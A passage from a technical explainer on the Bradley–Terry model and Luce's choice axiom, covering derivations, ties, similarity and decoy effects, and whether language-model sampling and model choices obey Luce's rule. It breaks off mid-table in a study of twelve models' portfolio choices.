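Elo ratings are scores on a different scale, on which 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. One unit of score is about 174 points, so A's lead of 0.417 over B in the example is about 72 points. If k is equivalent to 20 points, A gains 7.9 points for beating B and drops 12.1 for losing. These changes cancel out on average if A wins 60.3% of the time, which is the rate the ratings predict.

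With a fixed k the ratings never settle, because each new result moves them. They also depend on the order of the results, since recent results count for more than old ones. This weighting is useful for chess players, whose skill changes over the years. When strengths are constant it only adds noise, and a maximum likelihood fit, which weights every result equally, is more accurate.

### Other routes to the same formula

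Luce's axiom is one of many assumptions that lead to the Bradley–Terry formula. Hamilton and colleagues collect two dozen such assumptions, three of which show how much the case for the model depends on the setting.

Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber started in 1963 from the idea that a player's total number of wins contains all the information about that player's strength. Suppose three results in a tournament form a circle: A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Reversing all three leaves every player's total unchanged, so if only totals matter, the circle must be equally likely in either direction. This is the product rule, and strengths follow from it.

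The argument is persuasive in sport, where organisers of round-robin tournaments already rank players by wins. It is less persuasive when the aim is to test whether a chooser is consistent, because the direction of a circle of preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) is then part of the evidence, and win totals don't record it.

A second derivation, by Robert Henery in 1986 and Harry Joe in 1988, uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a set of outcomes is. It requires only that each option's expected wins equal its observed wins. Many sets of win rates usually meet this requirement. In the example, A could beat B and B could beat C at any common rate x between 30% and 100%, as long as A beats C at a rate of 130% − x. The principle of maximum entropy selects the set that leaves the results most uncertain, so as to assume as little as possible beyond the totals. To find it, one maximises

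−Σ n(i, j) [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], with p = P(i beats j),

subject to the requirement on wins. The solution has log-odds of the form s(i) − s(j), with one number per option, which is the Bradley–Terry model. In the example it gives x = 60.3%, the same as maximum likelihood.

This makes the model a reasonable default for someone who knows only the win totals. But this derivation provides no evidence about how anyone chooses, and Luce doubted that the principle applied to choice. Hamilton and colleagues also show that this derivation and the first are both instances of one general fact about exponential families, a large class of statistical models, so their agreement should not count as two separate pieces of support.

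In the third derivation, two teams score at random moments, at constant average rates v(i) and v(j), and the first to score wins. Team i wins with probability v(i) / (v(i) + v(j)). The psychologist R. J. Audley proposed a similar race between competing responses in 1960. The strengths here are scoring rates, which one could in principle measure separately, so this derivation can be tested in a way that the other two cannot.

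The result also depends on the rules of the race. Suppose A, B and C score at rates of 4, 2 and 1, and the first to score twice wins. A beats B 74.1% of the time, B beats C just as often, and A beats C 89.6% of the time. The product rule would give 89.1% for A against C, so the Bradley–Terry model no longer holds exactly, although few experiments could detect the difference. Hal Stern showed in 1990 that as the number of points needed to win increases, the race approaches Thurstone's model with normal fluctuations.

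### Ties and full rankings

The basic model has no place for a tie. The simplest remedy is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as the Elo system does. In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson gave ties a probability of their own, by setting the three possible results in the ratio

i wins : j wins : tie = v(i) : v(j) : c √(v(i) v(j)).

The constant c controls how common ties are and has to be estimated along with the strengths. When c is 1, equally strong options tie one time in three. Options with strengths of 4 and 1 tie 29% of the time, while the stronger one wins 57% of the time and the weaker one 14%, and options with strengths of 100 and 1 tie only 9% of the time. Among comparisons with a winner, the odds that i beats j are still v(i) to v(j).

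The two treatments can give quite different strengths. With strengths of 4 and 1, counting ties as half-wins gives the stronger option 71.4% of the points, which corresponds to a strength ratio of 2.5 in the basic model instead of 4. Davidson's formula is a natural choice when a tie is worth half a win, because each option's wins plus half its ties take the place of its win total. Hunter also describes an alternative by P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper, in which a judge estimates the difference between two scores with some error and declares a tie if the estimated difference is below a threshold.

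The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to judges who rank several options. It treats a ranking as a series of choices by Luce's rule, in which the judge picks the best option, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With strengths of 6, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, the ranking A, B, C has probability 6/10 × 3/4 = 45%. The probabilities of the three rankings that place A above B add up to 66.7%, the same as for a direct comparison of A with B. Hunter proves that this agreement holds in general, so the same strengths can describe rankings of different lengths. However, the model depends on judges choosing from best to worst. In the example, the odds that C rather than B comes last are 3.26 when all three are present and 3 when A is absent, so choices of the worst option do not follow Luce's rule.

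In Hunter's NASCAR data, with up to 43 drivers in each race, the model's scores account for the strength of the other drivers in each race, which average finishing places do not. But a score can be based on very little data. A driver who entered one race and came fourth has a score of 4.15, with a standard error of 1.57, while the driver with the best average place among those who raced all season has a score of 2.08.

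Researchers can also split each ranking into pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model to those pairs. A ranking of four options yields six pairs, but they all come from one judgment, so treating them as independent overstates how much information the data contain.

### Sampling error and sparse comparisons

In the example, A's score exceeds B's by 0.417, with a standard error of 0.169. A 95% confidence interval for the rate at which A beats B therefore runs from about 52% to 68%. The direct comparisons between A and B alone would give a standard error of 0.204. Adding the results against C reduces the standard error as much as 47 more comparisons between A and B would. This gain in precision is one of the model's main practical advantages, but if the product rule does not hold, the results against C bias the estimate for A and B.

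Hunter advises caution with these standard errors because they are only large-sample approximations. In any finite set of comparisons, an option has some chance of winning or losing every time, which would make its estimated score infinite. The true standard deviation of the estimate is therefore not finite.

Comparing every pair is impractical when there are many options, since a thousand options form 499,500 pairs. Fang and colleagues review recent theory on how few of these pairs are enough. The standard assumption is that each pair is included independently with the same probability p. As the number of options n increases, the largest error in any score shrinks towards zero provided that p is at least of the order of ln(n)/n. No method could work with a much smaller p, because some options would probably have no comparisons. For a thousand options, the threshold is about 0.7% of pairs,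 or some 3,450, which compares each option with about seven others on average. The theory gives only the order of magnitude, so a careful design would include several times as many pairs.

Some real data sets meet this standard comfortably. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,499 short statements from hearings in the US Congress. Online workers had compared the statements in pairs for how much the speaker was grandstanding. They judged 38,348 pairs, less than 1% of those possible, but each statement was compared with about 22 others on average, which is more than ln(3,499), or about 8.

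The precision of the estimated scores depends on which options are compared as well as on the number of comparisons. If two groups of options are linked only by 100 comparisons between one member of each, the standard error of any score difference between the groups is at least 0.2, however many comparisons are made within them. Professional tennis has a milder version of this problem, since players from different decades are connected only through chains of opponents whose careers overlapped. Fang and colleagues measured how well connected four sets of comparisons were, and the tennis data scored far lower than the other three.

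Most of this theory also assumes that the choice of pairs to compare does not depend on the options' strengths. Knockout tournaments violate this assumption because only winners advance. So do schemes that pick each new pair based on earlier results.

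## Random utility and the problem of similar options

The Bradley–Terry formula turns scores into win rates, but it doesn't explain why the same chooser picks A today and B tomorrow. Random utility models offer an explanation, in which each option's total is its fixed score plus random noise, and the chooser picks the option with the highest total. The noise is new each time, so the choice can change even though the scores don't. Thurstone's 1927 theory is a random utility model with normally distributed noise. With a particular other noise distribution, the model gives Luce's rule exactly, on menus of every size.

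### Gumbel noise and normal noise

The noise that produces Luce's rule has a Gumbel distribution, which older papers call the double exponential. The probability that a Gumbel noise term falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The distribution has a longer tail towards high values. Luce and Suppes reported in 1965 that Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley had found the connection, and Yellott gives a short proof.

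The proof turns the contest for the highest total into a race. To make a Gumbel noise term, draw a waiting time Y from the exponential distribution with mean 1, which describes the wait for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment, and take −ln Y. Option i's total is then

s(i) − ln Y(i) = ln v(i) − ln Y(i) = −ln(Y(i)/v(i)),

so the highest total belongs to the option with the shortest waiting time Y(i)/v(i). Dividing by v(i) speeds up the clock, so that option i's event now arrives at an average rate of v(i). Option i wins if its event arrives at some time t and no other event has arrived by then:

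P(i, M) = ∫ v(i) exp(−v(i)t) × Π exp(−v(j)t) dt = v(i) / Σ v(j).

The integral is over all times t ≥ 0, the product is over the other options, and the sum is over the whole menu. This extends the race between two teams in the previous section to any number of teams.

Programmers can use this result to sample from a language model. They divide each logit by the temperature, add independent Gumbel noise and take the token with the largest total, which selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. The noise is only a way of making the random draw, so it isn't evidence that anything inside the network fluctuates.

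With Thurstone's normal noise, let each noise term have standard deviation σ. If the terms are independent, their difference has standard deviation σ√2, and

P(i beats j) = Φ((s(i) − s(j)) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The difference between two Gumbel terms follows the logistic distribution, whose curve is so close to the normal one after rescaling that the two models nearly agree on pairs.

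Luce's model (Gumbel noise) and Thurstone's model (normal noise) differ more on larger menus than on pairs. The highest of k independent Gumbel terms has the same distribution as a single term shifted up by ln k, so k copies of an option together act like one option with k times the strength. If a menu holds two copies of A and two of B, both options' scores rise by ln 2 and their shares stay the same. With normal noise, the highest of two draws varies less than a single draw, so the same difference in scores gives the stronger option a larger share. If A beats B 75% of the time under Thurstone's model, one of the two copies of A wins about 79% of the time on the doubled menu.

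### Why pairs cannot identify the noise

Yellott asked in 1977 whether any noise other than Gumbel noise gives Luce's rule. He considered models in which the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution for every option. With two options, the noise affects the choice only through the difference between the two noise terms. Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick had shown in 1957 that such a model agrees with the Bradley–Terry formula exactly when this difference has a logistic distribution.

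Several kinds of noise meet this condition. The simplest alternative is Gumbel noise with its sign reversed, so that the longer tail points towards low values. Reversing both terms only swaps their roles in the difference, which is still logistic. For A, B and C with strengths of 6, 3 and 1, the two kinds of noise give these results, in per cent:

| Noise | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Shares of A, B and C on the full menu |
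|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 66.7 | 75 | 85.7 | 60, 30, 10 |
| Reversed Gumbel | 66.7 | 75 | 85.7 | 63.5, 30.6, 6.0 |

With reversed noise, C usually wins a pair because its opponent had an unusually low draw. To win on the full menu, it needs both A and B to have low draws. No number of pairwise choices could distinguish the two models, but a few hundred choices from the full menu probably would.

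Another alternative, based on work by R. G. Laha in 1964, takes a full page of formulas to define, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to build a theory of choice on it. He also proved that neither alternative matches Luce's rule on every menu of three options. If a model with independent, identically distributed noise matches the rule on every menu of two and three options, its noise must be Gumbel, apart from a shift or a change of scale.

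The theorem requires the noise to be independent. Adding the same random amount to every total on a given occasion never changes which total is highest, so many models with correlated noise make the same predictions as Gumbel noise. Menus of three cannot distinguish some unusual noise distributions from each other, contrary to Yellott's conjecture, but the result for Gumbel noise still holds.

The biologist Richard Dawkins's threshold model of 1969 shows how little a good fit on pairs can reveal. Each option has a threshold, lower for better options, and a level of excitation varies at random. If the excitation is above only one option's threshold, the chooser picks that option. If it is above both, the chooser picks either with equal probability, and if it is below both, the chooser waits for a new level. Yellott notes that this model, Luce's rule and Thurstone's normal model all fitted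 Dawkins's extensive data on pairs very well. On a menu of three, however, the threshold model predicts that the worst option is chosen exactly two thirds as often as when it is paired with the best, however good the middle option is. Yellott considered this prediction much too strong to be true in general.

### Equal noise and strong stochastic transitivity

Strong stochastic transitivity holds in every model with independent, identically distributed noise, so pairwise choices alone can test this whole class of models. In such a model, an option's win rate depends only on its score minus its rival's, and it increases with that difference. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, neither difference is negative. A's score minus C's is the sum of the two differences, so it is at least as large as either, and A's win rate over C is at least as high as either of the other two win rates.

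Noise of unequal size can break strong stochastic transitivity. For example, suppose that a diner's enjoyment of three restaurants varies independently from visit to visit, with a normal distribution. Restaurant A has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 3, because its cook is erratic. B has a mean of 1 and C a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The win rates are

A over B: Φ(0.2/3.04) = 52.6%

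B over C: Φ(1/0.71) = 92.1%

A over C: Φ(1.2/3.04) = 65.3%.

A beats B more often than not, but it beats C far less often than B does. From the rates for A over B and B over C, the product rule would predict that A beats C 92.9% of the time. The majority order is still A, B, C. When the noise is normal and independent, the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time, so majority preferences cannot form a cycle.

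Majority choices can form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) if the noise is correlated in certain ways. For example, a person's ranking might change from day to day, which can make their majority choices over many days intransitive even though each day's choices are consistent. In *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober recommend abandoning weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that majority choices be transitive, as a model of transitive individual preferences.

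### Debreu's records and the two buses

The economist Gérard Debreu reviewed Luce's book in 1960 and objected to the axiom with an example. A listener can choose a Debussy quartet or either of two recordings of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony by different conductors. The listener picks the Debussy three times in five against either Beethoven recording and has no preference between the two conductors, so the strengths are 3, 2 and 2. When all three records are available, Luce's rule gives the Debussy only 3/7 of the choices. The rule therefore predicts that a listener who usually prefers Debussy to Beethoven will usually choose Beethoven, just because there are two recordings of the symphony.

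Later writers used buses instead of records. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take the train or a red bus, and the company adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. If the commuter is indifferent to colour, all three options have the same strength, and Luce's rule predicts that the train's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. More plausibly, the train keeps its half and each bus gets a quarter, which changes the odds of the train over the red bus from 1 to 2.

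The error grows with the number of copies. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives the example of a commuter who chooses a bus over the train 60% of the time, whatever the bus's colour. If buses in three colours are available, the commuter should still take the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%, but Luce's rule would give the train 2/11, or 18%, and each bus 27%.

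The Bradley–Terry model fits all the pair rates in these examples, so Debreu's objection, in this form, concerns only larger menus. In Ragain and Ugander's version, the listener prefers one conductor to the other, although the Debussy does equally well against both. The Bradley–Terry model rules this out, because two records that do equally well against the Debussy must have equal strengths, and each would then be chosen half the time when they are paired with each other. Yet the listener's preference is easy to understand, because the two records differ only in conductor and the choice between them depends entirely on that difference, which may hardly matter when either is compared with the Debussy.

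The examples therefore lead to two predictions. A copy added to a larger menu should take its share mainly from the option it resembles. When two similar options are compared directly, the result should be more lopsided than their records against other opponents imply. Replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise does not produce this lopsided result, because any model with independent noise of equal size also gives the two conductors equal scores.

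Researchers can test the prediction for larger menus by adding a clone of one option, and they have also done this with AI models. Votes between two options can test only the prediction for pairs. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested that prediction in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using votes between related language models on the website Chatbot Arena.

### Correlated noise

The buses probably share most of what makes a commuter want to take one on a particular day. If heavy traffic makes the red bus less attractive, it does the same to the blue one. In a random utility model, this means that their noise terms are correlated. Suppose that all noise terms are normal with standard deviation σ, and that the terms for i and j have correlation ρ. The shared part of the noise cancels out when the chooser compares the two totals, and

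P(i beats j) = Φ((s(i) − s(j)) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ)))).

A given difference in scores matters more when the correlation is higher. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.75 has the same effect as doubling the difference. For example, if i's score is higher by half a standard deviation, i wins 63.8% of the time when ρ = 0 and 76.0% when ρ = 0.75.

Correlated noise also produces the expected result on larger menus. Suppose that all three scores are equal, that the noise for the two buses has correlation ρ, and that the noise for the train is independent of both. The train's share is then

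1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π).

The share is 1/3 at ρ = 0, as in Luce's rule. It rises to 42% at ρ = 0.75 and approaches 1/2 as ρ approaches 1. The correlation that makes the buses easier to tell apart therefore also makes them compete mainly with each other.

This flexibility makes the model harder to use. Ten options have 45 pairwise correlations, and on larger menus there is usually no simple formula for the choice shares. Bakshi and colleagues point out that pairwise choices cannot identify the full set of correlations, so a researcher has to bring in outside information about which options are alike.

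### Nested logit

The nested logit model, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, keeps formulas close to Luce's by sorting the options into groups called nests. Each nest N has a parameter λ between 0 and 1, and lower values mean that its members are more alike. The probability of choosing option i is the probability of choosing its nest times the probability of choosing i within the nest:

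P(i within N) = exp(s(i)/λ) / Σ exp(s(j)/λ)

P(N) is proportional to (Σ exp(s(j)/λ))^λ.

Both sums run over the members of N that are on the menu. The two steps are only a way of writing the probabilities, so the model does not require anyone to choose a nest first.

If a menu has only two options and both belong to the same nest, the log-odds of i over j are (s(i) − s(j))/λ, so dividing by λ widens the score gap. In the table, the buses form one nest and the train is alone in another. The share columns assume that all three options have a score of 0. The last column assumes that the red bus scores 0.5 higher than the blue bus and that the train is not on the menu. All figures are percentages.

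| λ | Train's share | Each bus's share | Red bus beats blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 62.2 |
| 0.5 | 41.4 | 29.3 | 73.1 |
| 0.25 | 45.7 | 27.2 | 88.1 |
| Approaching 0 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

At λ = 1 the model is Luce's rule. At lower values, the odds between two options in the same nest still do not depend on the other options available. Luce's condition fails only for options in different nests, whose odds change when one of those nests gains or loses members.

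The choice of nests is not always obvious. A night train resembles a day train in some ways and a hotel in others, but in the basic model it can belong to only one nest. Ragain and Ugander say in one passage that nested logit is not a random utility model, but elsewhere in the same paper they mention known conditions under which it is. One such condition is that λ is above 0 and no higher than 1. With λ above 1, adding a member to a nest can increase the share of another member, which no random utility model allows.

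### Elimination by aspects

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a different explanation in 1972. In his model, elimination by aspects, each option is a set of features, or aspects, each with a positive weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option remains. The chooser ignores any aspect that all the remaining options share, because it cannot eliminate any of them.

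For example, the train might have a single aspect with weight 4, while the buses share an aspect with weight 3 and each has a colour of its own with weight 1. Both buses then have a total weight of 4, and each pair of options splits evenly. When all three options are available, the weights add up to 9. The chooser picks the train's aspect with probability 4/9, which settles the choice. With probability 3/9, the chooser picks the shared bus aspect, which eliminates the train, and then chooses between the buses by colour. The train's share is therefore 44.4%, and the buses split the rest evenly, with 27.8% each.

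On menus of two, only the aspects that one option has and the other lacks affect the result:

P(x beats y) = (weight of x's own aspects) / (weight of x's own aspects + weight of y's own aspects).

Suppose the commuter now likes red more, so the weight of red rises to 2. The red bus then beats the train 5 times in 9, while the blue bus still splits evenly with the train. From these two rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the red bus beats the blue bus 55.6% of the time. Elimination by aspects predicts 66.7%, because it ignores the aspect that both buses share.

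A small advantage can even decide every choice between two otherwise identical options. In an example that Tversky credited to L. J. Savage, someone finds it hard to choose between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. Adding a dollar to the Paris trip hardly changes that choice, but the person would always take Paris with the dollar over Paris without it. If A is Paris with the dollar, B is Paris alone and C is Rome, A beats B every time but beats C only about half the time, which violates strong stochastic transitivity.

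Gul and colleagues propose an attribute rule that is simpler than Tversky's procedure. The chooser picks an attribute by Luce's rule, then uses a second formula of the same type to pick one of the options that have it. In one of their examples, airline r serves two destinations that a traveller likes equally, airline s serves only the first, and airline t only the second. Against s alone, r wins three times in four, because it gets every trip to the second destination and half of those to the first. On the full menu r's share is 1/2, whereas Luce's rule, fitted to the pair rates, would give it 3/5. Here r shares a destination with each rival, although s and t have no destination in common. Under Tversky's model r would win every time, since neither rival has an aspect that r lacks.

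The paper stresses that attributes depend on the chooser rather than on the objects. A commuter who cares about colour but not the type of vehicle may see a red bus as more like a red train than like a blue bus. A researcher who assigns attributes from physical descriptions can therefore get the similarities wrong. The paper shows how to derive them from choices instead, but this requires a much greater variety of menus than most experiments offer.

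### Mixtures of Luce choosers

Similarity effects can appear in pooled data even if every individual obeys Luce's rule. Suppose half the commuters in a town give the train a strength of 99 and each bus a strength of 1, while the other half give the train 1 and each bus 99. With one bus, the train gets 50% of all trips. Adding a second bus reduces the train's share to 98.0% in the first group and 0.5% in the second, or 49.3% overall. The new bus takes nearly all its passengers from the old one because the commuters who favor one bus also favor the other.

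Economists call such a mixture a mixed logit model. Ragain and Ugander cite a theorem by McFadden and Kenneth Train that such mixtures can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as desired. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from pooled choices alone whether individuals violate Luce's rule or merely differ from each other. The same problem arises for one person whose tastes change between occasions. The experimenter needs many choices by the same person under constant conditions to separate the two explanations.

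### Experiments on similar options

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1963) took up Debreu's question in *Probabilities of choices among very similar objects*, which they describe as an experiment to decide between two models. Their introductory example is a person who prefers tea to coffee and is offered a tray with one cup of tea and two of coffee. Under Luce's rule, a person who chooses tea over coffee 60% of the time would take tea from this tray only 3 times in 7.

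In 1969 Tversky and J. Edward Russo tested the prediction for pairs by asking people which of two geometric figures had the larger area. The areas were easier to tell apart when the figures had similar shapes, so one number per figure could not account for the choices. Differences in taste cannot explain this result, because area is a physical quantity and each question had a correct answer. Bakshi and colleagues list these two studies among several from 1963 to 1994 that found sharper discrimination between similar options in pairs.

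In 1971, David Rumelhart and James Greeno asked 234 students which of two famous people they would rather spend an hour talking to. Three politicians, three athletes and three film stars made up the 36 pairs. The Bradley–Terry model did not fit the answers. Its chi-square statistic, which measures misfit, was 78.2, compared with about 28 expected from a correct model. Tversky and Shmuel Sattath later fitted a model in which celebrities from the same profession share aspects. With only three more parameters, its statistic was 30.0, compared with about 25 expected from a correct model. However, each student judged each pair only once, so the Bradley–Terry model's poor fit could also come from differences between students, some of whom liked sport and others politics.

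Tversky's 1972 paper avoids this problem in an experiment with menus of three, because he analysed each of the eight participants separately. The participants chose between patterns of dots, between gambles and between college applicants. Luce's rule worked reasonably well for the dots. For the gambles and applicants, adding an option mostly reduced how often participants chose the option it resembled, as Debreu's example suggests. The sample was small, but each participant made many choices.

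### The attraction effect

Similarity sometimes has the opposite effect. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto added a decoy to menus of two products. The decoy was worse than one product, the target, in some respect and better in none, but it was better than the other product in at least one respect. For example, if the target is an expensive, central flat and the other option is a cheap, distant one, the decoy might be as central as the target but even more expensive. Hardly anyone should choose the decoy, but adding it increased the target's share, which is called the attraction effect. Across product categories such as cars, beers and restaurants, the increase averaged about nine percentage points.

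No random utility model can produce this result. If the target has the highest total on a menu of three, it still has the highest total when the decoy is removed. The target therefore wins on the smaller menu whenever it would have won on the larger one, so adding an option cannot increase its share, a condition called regularity. The argument holds for noise of any shape, size or correlation, and for mixtures of different people. It assumes only that adding an option does not change the totals of the others.

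Because of regularity, Luce's rule, Thurstone's model, nested logit with λ no higher than 1, and mixed logit cannot produce the attraction effect. Neither can elimination by aspects, which is also a random utility model, or the attribute rule, as Gul and colleagues prove. These models were designed for options that take share from similar ones, whereas a decoy increases the share of the option it resembles. A model can explain that increase only if it lets the menu affect the comparison itself, as the random-walk model of Ragain and Ugander does. When three options beat each other in a circle, their model gives each option one third of the choices, so an option chosen only 20% of the time against a single rival rises to one third when the third option is added.

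Itamar Simonson and Tversky reported further examples in 1992, with roughly 100 people in each group. When people chose between six dollars and an elegant pen, 36% took the pen. When a less attractive pen was also offered, 2% took that one, and the share taking the elegant pen rose to 46%. In another experiment, people split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 one. When a $470 camera was added, 22% chose the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. This pattern, in which an option gains share by becoming the middle one, is called the compromise effect.

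These results are stronger evidence against Luce's rule than against regularity. In the camera experiment, the $240 camera's share among people who chose one of the two cheaper cameras rose from 50% to 72%, a change of more than three standard errors. Its share of the whole menu rose only from 50% to 57%, about one standard error. The pen's ten-point gain is about one and a half standard errors. The case against regularity therefore depends more on repeated experiments than on any one of these comparisons.

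Attempts to repeat the attraction effect have had mixed results. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that the effect appeared mainly when numbers described the options, as in Huber's experiments, and usually disappeared when people saw pictures or tasted the products. The effect is evidence that regularity can fail, but it does not show that most everyday choices violate it.

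### Why Luce's rule is still in use

In a 1977 retrospective, Luce discussed a number of the empirical studies of his axiom and called it a canon of probabilistic rationality. He thought this role might be its greatest strength and "one reason it continues to be used" (quoted by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues). This defends the axiom as a norm, so evidence that people violate it is no objection. But Debreu's listener also violates the axiom if adding a second Beethoven recording leaves the Debussy's share unchanged, and that is not irrational. The norm seems most convincing when the options are about equally different from one another.

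The rule is also a useful descriptive baseline. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note that researchers in economics and other fields use it extensively, under the name multinomial logit. Several of its rivals contain it as a special case. Nested logit reduces to Luce's rule when every λ is 1, and elimination by aspects does so when no two options share an aspect. A researcher can therefore start with one number per option, add a parameter for similarity, and measure how much the predictions improve. If similarity is the only problem, the likely errors are also known in advance, since Luce's rule gives a group of near-copies too large a combined share and makes choices between them look too even.

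When only two options are compared, the error in Luce's rule can be too small to notice. With λ = 0.8, an option that should beat its near-copy 60% of the time under Luce's rule wins 62.4% of the time. Even if the 60% prediction were known exactly, an experimenter would need more than 3,000 comparisons of that pair to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The same λ has a bigger effect on a larger menu. With a train and two buses, all equally good, it raises the train's share from 33.3% to 36.5%. Each further copy of the bus widens this gap as a proportion of the share that Luce's rule predicts.

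## Whether a language model's own choices obey Luce's rule

A language model draws its next token by Luce's rule, because softmax gives token i a strength of exp(z(i)/T), where z(i) is its logit and T the temperature. The odds of token i over token j are

exp((z(i) − z(j))/T),

and no third token appears in the expression. Take the earlier example of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, which have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% at temperature 1. If the software blocks the third token, as some programs do to force an answer into a fixed format, the other two rise to 73% and 27%, and the odds between them stay at 2.7. Halving the temperature squares all the odds, so these become 7.4.

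Researchers have to estimate strengths from many repeated choices when the chooser is human, but they can read the logits directly when the chooser is a model with public weights. Buchanan and Foster (2026) base their method on these direct readings in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also stops the computation before the random draw. The same prompt then gives the same probabilities every time, because the variation in a model's answers comes only from the draw.

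### Blocking an option and rewriting the menu

Constant odds within one prompt are not evidence about a model's preferences, because any list of positive probabilities has this property. For example, if three options have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, removing the last and rescaling the other two to add up to 100% gives 62.5% and 37.5%, and the odds are still 5 to 3. Within one prompt, any method that draws tokens in proportion to fixed positive weights therefore satisfies Luce's choice axiom, not only the method based on Gumbel noise that *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) recommends partly because it "uniquely satisfies" the axiom.

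Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when the rest of the menu changes. A language model's menu is part of its prompt, so adding milk to a choice between tea and coffee changes the prompt, and the network computes new logits for every token. The odds of tea over coffee stay the same only if the gap between their two logits is the same in both prompts, which has to be tested.

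*Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about the importance of family. When the possible answers include "not at all important", a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important", odds of 12 to 1. When the prompt omits "not at all important", which had received hardly any probability, the figures might be 75% and 15%, or 5 to 1. If the software had kept the original prompt and only blocked that answer, the odds would have stayed at 12 to 1.

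### Long replies, truncation and synonyms

A whole reply's probability, the product of its tokens' probabilities, can also serve as the reply's strength. But lowering the temperature affects the odds between whole replies differently from the odds between tokens.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two tokens, a and b, and two-token replies. The first token is a with probability 0.6. The second token is a with probability 0.9 after an a, and 0.5 after a b. The table shows the probability of each reply, in per cent.

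| Reply | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 on each token | Squared and rescaled as whole replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 54 | 68.4 | 77.7 |
| ab | 6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| ba | 20 | 15.4 | 10.7 |
| bb | 20 | 15.4 | 10.7 |

The odds of aa over ba are 2.7 at temperature 1. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole replies squares these odds to 7.3, but applying it to each token gives only 4.4. The results differ because softmax rescales the probabilities at each token. The squared probabilities of the next token add up to 0.82 after an a and 0.5 after a b, and dividing by the smaller sum favours replies that begin with b. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two methods agree only if the product of these sums is the same for every possible reply.

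Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that lowering the temperature for each token is equivalent to sharpening the distribution over whole replies. Sampling exactly from the sharpened distribution is infeasible because it requires summing over all possible replies, so their algorithm approximates it by repeatedly redrawing parts of a reply. On mathematics, coding and science questions, this raised the scores of models without reinforcement learning nearly to the level that such training achieves, and sometimes above it. The difference between the two methods is a reason to ask for single-token answers, such as A or B, when testing Luce's rule, because the temperature has a known effect on the odds only for those answers.

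Operators often exclude improbable tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds p. The remaining tokens keep their relative odds, as in the extended Luce rules described earlier, but truncation can still violate the axiom even within one prompt. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and p = 0.9, the first two tokens total 91%, so the third is excluded. If the software blocks the first token, the second has only 73%, so the third stays in with 27%. When all three tokens are available, the chance of drawing the second or third is also 27%. By Luce's multiplication equation, the third should then get 27% of 27%, or about 7%, rather than zero. Buchanan and Foster switched truncation off in their experiment because it breaks the softmax over the full vocabulary.

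Different tokens can also express the same answer. Suppose that a model asked to name a drink gives "coffee" 30%, "tea" 25% and "Tea" 15%. Tea is the more probable drink, by 40% to 30%, although "coffee" is the most probable token. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 0.09 to 0.085 in favor of coffee. Changing the temperature can therefore reverse the order of two meanings, though never of two tokens. Ari Holtzman and colleagues named this problem surface form competition in 2021. Single-letter answers do not avoid it entirely, because the vocabulary may contain the letter in upper and lower case, with and without a space before it. Buchanan and Foster found five to eight tokens for each of their labels in the open-weight models and added up the tokens' probabilities.

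### Portfolio choices by twelve models

Researchers have run menu tests in which models choose investments, label short texts or judge rival answers to a prompt. In Buchanan and Foster's investment test, each prompt described two portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation and told the model to reply with only A or B. Returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Buchanan and Foster read the logits for seven open-weight models, sampled repeated answers from the Claude and GPT models, and used the probabilities that Google reports for the first token for Gemini. All models answered without writing out any reasoning.

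To test independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), they added a portfolio C with a lower expected return and a higher risk than both A and B. This differs from the decoys of the attraction effect, which are worse than only one of the two original options. Since both A and B are clearly better than C, its presence gives no obvious reason to favour either of them. If D is the change in the log-odds of A over B when C joins the menu, the IIA index is

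I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)).

An index of 1 means that the odds did not change. An index I below 1 means that they rose or fell by a factor of 2/I − 1, so an index of 0.5 means a threefold change. The third column of the table gives this factor. Each index is an average over many menus, so the factor is the change that would produce that index if the change were the same on every menu.

| Model | IIA index | Change in odds | Transitivity | Identical options |
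|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | 1.2 | 0.994 | 0.836 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.824 | 1.4 | 0.994 | 0.088 |
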